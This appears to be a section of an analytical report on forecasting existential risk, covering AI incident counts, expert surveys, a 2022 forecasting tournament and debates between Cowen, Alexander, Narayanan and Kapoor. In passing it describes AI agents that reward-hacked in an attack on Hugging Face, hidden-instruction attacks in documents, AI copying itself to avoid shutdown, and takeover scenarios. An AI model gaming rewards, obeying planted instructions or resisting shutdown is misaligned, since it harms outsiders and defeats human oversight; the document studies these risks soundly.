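| Weaker than feared | Mass political persuasion | 2018 and 2021 lists | Strong effects in experiments, limited use outside them |
| Not observed | Terrorist swarms; cars crashed with altered signs | 2018 list | No confirmed public case |
| Not observed | Amateurs making biological weapons with AI | Later warnings, especially from 2023 | No clear benefit in one trial of mid-2025 models |
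| Barely mentioned | Sexual deepfakes | One paragraph in the 2018 list | Common enough for population surveys |
| Barely mentioned | Delusions and dependence on chatbots | Scattered remarks in the 2021 list | Lawsuits, clinical reports, OpenAI's estimates |
| Missing | Hidden instructions in documents | General warning only, in the 2018 list | Research papers found in 2025 |

The rows are a selection, so the share of hits among them doesn't measure how good the forecasters were. The 2018 list alone has about twenty scenarios, and many of them, such as using AI to rank targets for fraud, would leave no public trace if they came true.

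### Why incident counts don't settle it

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* describes these figures as severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. It interprets the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe.

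The rise could be due to wider use rather than more dangerous systems. If the number of people harmed by a product goes up from 100 to 150 a year while the number of users triples, the risk to each user falls by half. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that self-harm incidents involving chatbots increased between the two periods it compares, but that use increased considerably faster, so each use became safer. It acknowledges that these estimates depend on poor data. A full account would also subtract any harm that the chatbots prevented, for instance by persuading someone to call a helpline.

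The counts also depend heavily on who collects them. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that all such collections suffer from reporting bias. One collection defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes most of what goes wrong in private conversations. For such harms, surveys and the companies' own records are better evidence than news reports.

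This matters especially for unforeseen dangers. A journalist can recognise a fraud or a car crash, but a slow change in how millions of people think or get on with each other, like most of the damage from leaded petrol, would not look like an incident.

### From small failures to large ones

After the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to deny that AI systems sometimes pursue a score in ways their developers neither want nor expect, and that this can harm outsiders. Ten years ago, a sceptic could still say that reward hacking happened only in video games. The attack removes that doubt about the argument for an AI catastrophe, but other doubts remain.

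Suppose a catastrophe of this kind happens only if advanced systems pursue the wrong aims outside the laboratory and people fail to stop them before the damage is permanent. In an invented example, a forecaster gives the first condition a 50 per cent chance, and the second a 10 per cent chance if the first is met, so she estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If the incidents of 2026 convince her completely of the first, her estimate doubles to 10 per cent. A colleague who agrees with her about the second condition but was already 95 per cent sure of the first goes from 9.5 to 10 per cent. The same incidents should therefore change a sceptic's estimate much more than that of a forecaster who was already worried.

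The incidents are harder to interpret as evidence about the second step. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within three days of its end, and OpenAI then contained the agents, which suggests that people can catch such failures. But OpenAI took a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible, and none of the agents was trying to take over the world. A more capable system might be harder to catch, or repairs made after small failures might make it safer. An incident that does limited damage can't show which of these effects will be larger.

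The absence of milder versions of a dangerous ability is also weak evidence of safety. AI companies often plan to watch for these versions and add protections once they appear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a milder version might appear only shortly before the dangerous one, or at the same time, leaving too little time to add protections. Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

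A successful test therefore proves that a system can do something, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't. This applies to the biology trial too, although that trial tested what novices could get out of the models, which is closer to the actual worry than a test of the model alone. A skilled evaluator may find abilities that an amateur would not.

### When the unforeseen danger comes from AI

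Attention to unforeseen dangers does not have to reduce attention to AI, because some unforeseen dangers come from AI. Hidden instructions, one of the rows missing from the table, were such a danger when the 2018 list appeared.

There is reason to expect more unpredicted harms. Barnett and Thiergart note that AI systems learn from different material than people do, and in different ways, so they may have abilities that nobody thinks to test. For example, a model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological danger that human experts would overlook.

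Many systems acting together can also cause harm that none would cause alone. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of ways AI could harm whole societies, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from different companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. People stepped in and prices recovered. *TASRA* then describes a hypothetical slower version, in which automated companies trade mostly with each other, gradually stop depending on human customers and use up resources that people need to live, even though each company behaves roughly as its owners intended.

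*TASRA* uses a fault tree, a method from safety engineering, to make its classification of harms complete. Each branching point is a question with only two possible answers, such as whether anyone in particular was responsible, so every possible harm falls into some category. One category covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, partly in case the other five leave something out. *TASRA* concedes that a complete classification can still be useless, and gives the example of sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

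New lists also tend to start from old ones. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks that other researchers have described, took the classification by Weidinger and colleagues as its first framework because it was widely cited and covered the common themes, then revised it over several rounds. Starting from existing work is sensible, but people who sort new reports under old headings may be slow to notice what the headings leave out, like the mechanics with the shortened fault tree.

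In Ord's table, unforeseen human-made dangers make up about 18 per cent of the total risk, and AI makes up 53 per cent. If a third of the unforeseen risk would come from AI, and Ord's figure for AI leaves it out, counting that overlap under AI instead would raise AI's share to about 59 per cent without changing the total.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap industrial chemical in 2035, factories make millions of tonnes of it, and in 2060 scientists find that it has been destroying something as important as the ozone layer. One person would call this a chemical disaster that nobody foresaw, and another would call it a harm from AI, since no human chemist would have found the substance so soon. Testing new chemicals more thoroughly would help in either case.

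## Surveys and tournaments: how experts' estimates treat the unknown

Few published estimates of existential risk include an entry for dangers that nobody has described. Ord's table has one, and so does a 2015 report on twelve global risks by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation. They estimated the chance that each risk would end all human life within a hundred years, or make civilisation collapse for good, and gave "unknown consequences" 0.1 per cent. Aird (2020) included their figures for named risks in a database of such estimates.

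| Cause | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 10% |
| Unknown or unforeseen | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% | part of "other", 2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% |

Pamlin and Armstrong rated unknown consequences ten times as dangerous as climate change or nanotechnology. The share of their total risk that comes from unknown consequences depends almost entirely on AI, for which they gave a range. That share is about three quarters if the risk from AI is zero and about 1 per cent if it is 10 per cent. Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers is 33 times theirs, though part of the difference may come from his definition of an existential catastrophe, which also covers a permanent dystopia.

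The same person can give very different numbers on different occasions. According to Aird's database, Armstrong said in a 2014 interview that humanity's chance of not surviving AI was between a third and a half, and that his number fluctuated a lot. A year later, the top of the range he published with Pamlin was 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, who is also in the database, said he had made up his estimate of the damage from badly aligned AI and would give different numbers if the interviewer asked again.

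In 2020 Ben Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. When asked about total and unforeseen risk, he said AI was the only one of Ord's estimates he meaningfully disagreed with. He would probably lower the other human-made risks too, because it is very hard to kill virtually everyone and because complex societies have re-emerged after past collapses. If he had kept Ord's other figures, AI would make up between 1 and 10 per cent of the total risk and unforeseen dangers at least a third. The unforeseen share would be much larger than in Ord's estimates, but only because the AI estimate is lower.

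Garfinkel has also argued that new risks look large at first and smaller as people learn more about them. He thinks that in about nine cases out of ten, people would become less worried about a possible threat if they could study it properly. They can do this for climate change but not yet for advanced AI. He still doesn't consider it irrational to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse, since the bad cases remain possible.

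### Asking about a danger without a name

A survey could ask for the probability that something missing from its list will cause human extinction. Organisers rarely ask this, mostly for practical reasons. They recruit respondents by field, and nobody is an expert on a danger that no one has described. They also want respondents to give reasons, and there is little to write about a cause that no one has thought of. Funders who plan to use the answers to choose between causes such as nuclear security and vaccine research would not know whom to pay to reduce the risk from unidentified dangers.

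More often, surveys include unknown dangers in a question about total risk. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median, or middle, estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. The medians for particular causes included 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. Participants could allow for unforeseen dangers in their estimate of total risk, but they did not have to state how much they had allowed.

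The 2008 answers also show how quickly a list of named dangers can become outdated. Participants rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as AI, but Ord's 2020 table had no separate row for nanotechnology. People who answer such surveys tend to have read the same books and one another's estimates. Aird therefore warns that the figures in his database are unlikely to be very independent, so ten people who all say 5 per cent may provide little more evidence than two or three would.

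### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by making people defend them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophic risk.

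The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Williams, who described the biological questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the institute recruited partly through organisations working on existential risk. According to the discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

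*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) outlines the tournament's rounds and uses its results to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after more debate everyone gave new individual forecasts. Teams also wrote up the best arguments on each side.

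Rewarding people for an accurate forecast of extinction is hard because nobody would be alive to receive the prize. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best earned higher scores. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast accurately.

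Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. Hadshar and the institute report that the participants with the highest scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the whole group. Better forecasters may be less worried, but superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

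These are the median forecasts for 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
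| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The expert estimates for each cause come from specialists in that cause, and there were only seven of them for pathogens. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but much less likely to cause extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests this is because some people would survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, while a hostile AI system could hunt them down.

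Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', though it covers more outcomes than extinction. AI's share of the total differs much less, at 53 per cent for Ord and about 38 per cent for the superforecasters. The experts' medians give a share of about 50 per cent. Some participants seem to consider the world more dangerous in general, since those who gave higher forecasts for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biology. This would help to explain why the level of risk varies so much more than AI's share of it.

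Despite the low forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. The exception was a question that asked participants to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answered it by giving the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI should receive less than nuclear risk overall, but that the existing effort on AI was further below what it should be.

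### Why subtraction doesn't reveal the unknown part

The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes such as asteroids add up to about 0.47 per cent. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. The difference of about 0.53 percentage points, more than half of the total, does not necessarily represent the probability they gave to dangers that nobody has described.

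However, medians don't add up like individual answers. Suppose that three forecasters think only AI and nuclear war could cause extinction:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Second | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 2 per cent, but the median total is 6 per cent. Subtracting one from the other suggests an unknown risk of 4 per cent, although none of the three believes there is any.

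The error can also go the other way. If the three forecasters put the risks from AI and nuclear war at 5 and 5 per cent, 5 and 1 per cent, and 1 and 5 per cent, and each added 2 per cent for unforeseen dangers, their totals would be 12, 8 and 8 per cent. The median total would be 8 per cent, but the median for each named cause would be 5 per cent. Subtracting both from the median total would give an impossible unknown risk of minus 2 per cent.

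The tournament's organisers asked about total risk separately instead of adding up the parts, so participants could contradict themselves. Some funders feared that discussing pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so the institute put those questions in separate surveys. Fewer people completed the post-tournament survey that supplies the pathogen forecasts. The total also covers dangers that people have described but the tournament did not ask about, such as nanotechnology. Even a correct subtraction of the listed risks from the total would therefore count these dangers with the unforeseen ones, whereas Ord keeps them separate.

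To find out how much risk participants assigned to unknown causes, the organisers would have to subtract each person's named risks from that person's total, then ask the person what the remainder covered. The experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that many would assign too little. The tournament results can't confirm or refute this, because there was no entry for unlisted causes.

The choice of average also affects comparisons between the named risks. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that, among individual forecasts that are very optimistic but above zero, those for nuclear war are higher than those for AI, although the median forecast is much higher for AI. So even the claim that forecasters consider AI the most likely cause of extinction depends on which forecasters it refers to.

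### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how far both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. Across three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For the gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

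Experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' estimates were further off. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Their AI forecasts are therefore a weaker reason to trust them on AI risk than they might appear.

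Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that present trends would continue. Many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen, which favored these rules. They would be useless for a danger that has never occurred. The no-change rule, for example, would have predicted the state of the ozone layer well for decades, until CFCs began to destroy it.

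The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. It compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the worried experts as worse forecasters, and the experts can't dismiss the superforecasters as merely lacking knowledge. The two sides may still not be equally likely to be right about 2100, because the questions covered only about three years and the scores were close together, which did little to separate good long-range forecasters from bad ones.

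The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are old. In May 2023 the institute asked some participants whether they wanted to change their answers, and according to Alexander, they mostly did not.

### Two camps and eight weeks

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the debate lacked depth. In an account that Alexander quotes, McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt that the discussion was spread over too many of the 59 questions. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent, still several times the experts' median.

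Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants' views may have failed to converge because they looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. If they had carefully weighed each new argument, their views should have moved closer together. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

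In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with a smaller project on AI risk alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Choosing people from the two extremes makes their disagreement easier to study, but it also partly determines the size of the gap between them.

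Over eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the gap.

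The two sides also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Suppose a sceptic's estimate starts at 1 per cent, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain warning sign will appear. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it does not, she will lower it to 0.41 per cent. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must be 1 per cent, because otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind.

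One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face gives them more reason to worry than they had in 2023. The concerned participants would worry somewhat less if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

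### Priors, pace and society's response

Much of the gap comes from the participants' priors, their beliefs before considering the details of AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. This is again the dispute over reference classes, and eight weeks of debate did not settle it.

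The sceptics' belief in slow change is a reason to lower the estimates for both AI and unforeseen dangers, but rejecting the comparison with large mammals is a reason to lower only the AI estimate.

Both sides thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI systems would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

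The disagreement about pace is therefore partly about how long people would have to respond. In the earlier tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, so a gap between the two groups remained.

Participants in the collaboration also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how hard it would be for even an advanced system to kill everyone. Someone who expects people to notice trouble and act in time can accept that AI will progress rapidly and still give a low estimate of the risk. The case histories are mixed evidence for that expectation, since thalidomide was withdrawn quickly but leaded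 petrol stayed in use for fifty years.

Over a longer period, the gap almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40 per cent among concerned participants and 30 per cent among sceptics. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole period, while the concerned participants placed most of it before 2100.

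The questions covered different outcomes as well as different dates, so time alone does not explain the agreement. A person could consider extinction nearly impossible and still fear a miserable future. Most of these sceptics evidently did not believe AI was harmless. Several described their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

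A thousand years also leaves plenty of time for dangers that nobody in 2023 could describe. If the main threat from AI is 400 years away, other inventions may change the world first, and some of them may be worse. The concerned participants' earlier dates leave much less time for other inventions to come first. Someone who expects AI to take over by 2045 can be very uncertain about the technology of 2200 and still regard AI as the immediate problem.

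### Later surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Yet the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, the same as in the group's first survey in 2016, although different people answered each survey.

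The wording of the question affected the estimates. AI Impacts asked some respondents about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5 per cent. It asked others about the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning the loss of control probably made a route to disaster easier to imagine. For anyone worried about unforeseen routes, the first question is better because it covers every way AI could cause the outcome, described or not.

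The answer format can matter far more. In a public survey the institute ran alongside its tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered with odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered with percentages. The discussion of the announcement includes two possible explanations. People may associate percentages with ordinary events such as elections and odds with lotteries, or the sample probabilities shown with the question may have influenced them. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less susceptible because they are used to probabilities or already have views on the subject. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still greatly change a forecast of 0.38 per cent.

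The institute has also surveyed technical and non-technical experts about AI progress. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030 but did not offer "none of these" as an answer, so a forecaster who expected something unlike all three had to pick the nearest. Organisers have good reason to leave that option out, since it would group together many different expectations that nobody could compare. Without it, however, the results can't show how many respondents expected none of the three.

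Both expert surveys can change an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they don't provide an estimate of AI's share of total risk because they cover only AI.

### What survival until 2100 would prove

Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts of extinction, and waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecasters are right. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.62 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and its AI experts gave 97 per cent. If a reader initially considers the two groups equally likely to have the right probability, and AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the reader should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

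The adversarial collaboration would provide a slightly better test because its participants' estimates were further apart. Someone who initially gives equal credence to the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent and the concerned participants' estimate of 20 per cent should become about 56 per cent confident in the sceptics' estimate if AI causes no existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the concerned participants' estimate.

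Forecasts of lesser events will be easier to check. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. Others are about public health emergencies and deaths from nuclear weapons. All the questions concern dangers and technologies that the organisers could already name in 2022.

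## Arguments over acting on AI risk now

Governments, companies and donors have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can know which forecasters were right. Some people treat that uncertainty as a reason not to worry much. Others would stop guessing at the probability of a catastrophe and prepare for surprises of every kind. A third group thinks AI risks should take priority.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

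The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument from ignorance shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cowen (2023) published it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and the Free Press, an American news site, reprinted it. He didn't set it out as a proof, but it has roughly these steps:

1. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring.
2. People can make imperfect predictions about the short-term effects of a radical technology, but nobody is good at predicting its effects over the medium or long term.
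3. AI is a radical technology.
4. Any particular story about where AI will lead is therefore unlikely to come true, including a story that ends in human extinction.
5. Arguing over such stories gives people an illusion that they can predict the future. It also makes them gloomier, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a whole society will hold together.
6. A long and detailed argument for an AI catastrophe should therefore impress nobody very much.
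7. Keeping the world as it is isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and gradual technological change, and that period is ending whatever they do about AI.
8. AI offers immense benefits, and waiting might hand the lead to China, so Americans "should take the plunge".

The first six steps are about how likely a catastrophe is, and the last two are about what to do. Cowen calls the attitude he recommends "radical agnosticism". He wants safety research to continue and has himself funded some work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

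Cowen credits printing with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but he also mentions Europe's wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He would still choose a world with the printing press "in a heartbeat". Most people alive today would probably agree, but a German farmer living through the Thirty Years' War in 1635 might not have.

Cowen's point about illusions is his best. Support theory similarly predicts that people will rate an event as more likely once someone has described its parts. Cowen's point also limits how much a clever argument should change anyone's estimate. Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 5 per cent chance and then hears a persuasive case for doom. If clever people would have found an equally persuasive case whether or not AI was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If they are twice as likely to find one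 when the danger is real, it should rise to about 9.5 per cent. But this is no reason to start near zero, and the same reasoning applies to persuasive cases for optimism.

His argument is weaker when he moves from particular stories to the risk as a whole. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict losing without being able to predict the moves. Many people who fear AI similarly think a far more capable system would probably get its way against humans, though they don't know how. A sceptic can answer that chess players are opponents by the rules of the game, while nobody knows whether AI systems and humans would be opponents. Pointing out that technology is unpredictable doesn't settle that dispute.

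Cowen himself expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, even though he says nobody makes that kind of forecast well.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), reducing the argument to the claim that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they didn't know what it was going to do.

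He then looked for a missing premise that would make Cowen's argument work. Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so AI probably won't either. Someone could count a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which wiped out humanity, and get a base rate of 0 per cent. Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its human or ape-like predecessor, and gets 100 per cent. Users of the forum LessWrong call this game "reference class tennis". Alexander's count is shaky, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have shared part of Africa for about half a million years, and modern humans had children with Neanderthals. But he needs it only to show that a base rate proves little until someone defends the choice of reference class, which Cowen had not done.

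Cowen may have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, but counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely, and listing them gives no reason to think they are. The aliens might want to study humans, convert them, buy uranium from them or settle on Venus. If a hundred such possibilities were counted equally, the chance that the aliens kill everyone would be 1 per cent. Anyone could then lower that estimate by inventing more stories, such as Alexander's example of aliens whose religion obliges them to give away gingerbread every 555 galactic years.

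Alexander argues against treating a danger as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus spread between people. By his account, nobody had done the studies yet, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either.

### What ignorance can't prove

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it also doesn't support the 33 per cent chance of extinction he gives in the same essay.

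He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as the nonsense sentence "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 per cent chance of being true. This relies on the same scenario counting that he had just made fun of, and the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are extinction from AI and everything else, each gets 50 per cent. Adding a third option, a permanent loss of human control without extinction, lowers the chance of extinction to 33 per cent, and a fourth would lower it to 25.

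Alexander didn't arrive at his 33 per cent in this way. He says he has thought about the question a lot, so the number comes from his beliefs about AI, most of which he doesn't set out in the essay. A reader can accept his whole reply to Cowen without having a reason to believe that number.

But his request that Cowen put a number on the "distant possibility" is fair, just as it was fair to ask Fermi what he meant by a remote one. Even a 1 per cent chance amounts to an expected loss of about 80 million people now alive.

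Cowen does have an answer that doesn't depend on a number. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and he replies that the world is taking off anyway. But people can still choose which changes to make. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria asked that nobody make them, and other biological research continued. AI companies could likewise build some kinds of system before others, or test them for longer, without returning the world to 1990.

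Both men have since made more definite forecasts than radical agnosticism seems to allow. In January 2025 Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because so much else in an economy changes slowly. That April he wrote that he considered OpenAI's model o3 to be artificial general intelligence already, but that its arrival was not much of a social event because people would take a long time to learn to use it. The same month, Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, which includes an ending where AI systems kill everyone. So they now disagree about how fast AI will change the world, and evidence can help resolve that disagreement.

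### Doing without the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, also distrust predictions of doom, but they are more interested in what governments should do with them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable model. Scientists can do both for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their size increases, and they can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds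 that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe present systems and not the future ones people fear.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

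Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record on events such as elections can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. When the true chance is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, only one event in a hundred falls below 1 per cent, and the second forecaster loses hardly any points on those. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher.

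To act legitimately, a government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to them, and in a liberal democracy that justification shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids companies to release AI models for anyone to download, it has to explain why to the people who would have used them, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10 per cent is a weak explanation.

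Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends the use of probabilities. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter. She thinks probabilities complement other tools such as scenario planning and let people see who predicts AI progress well. Another reason to state them is that a government that allows a release is acting as though the danger is small enough to accept, even if it gives no number.

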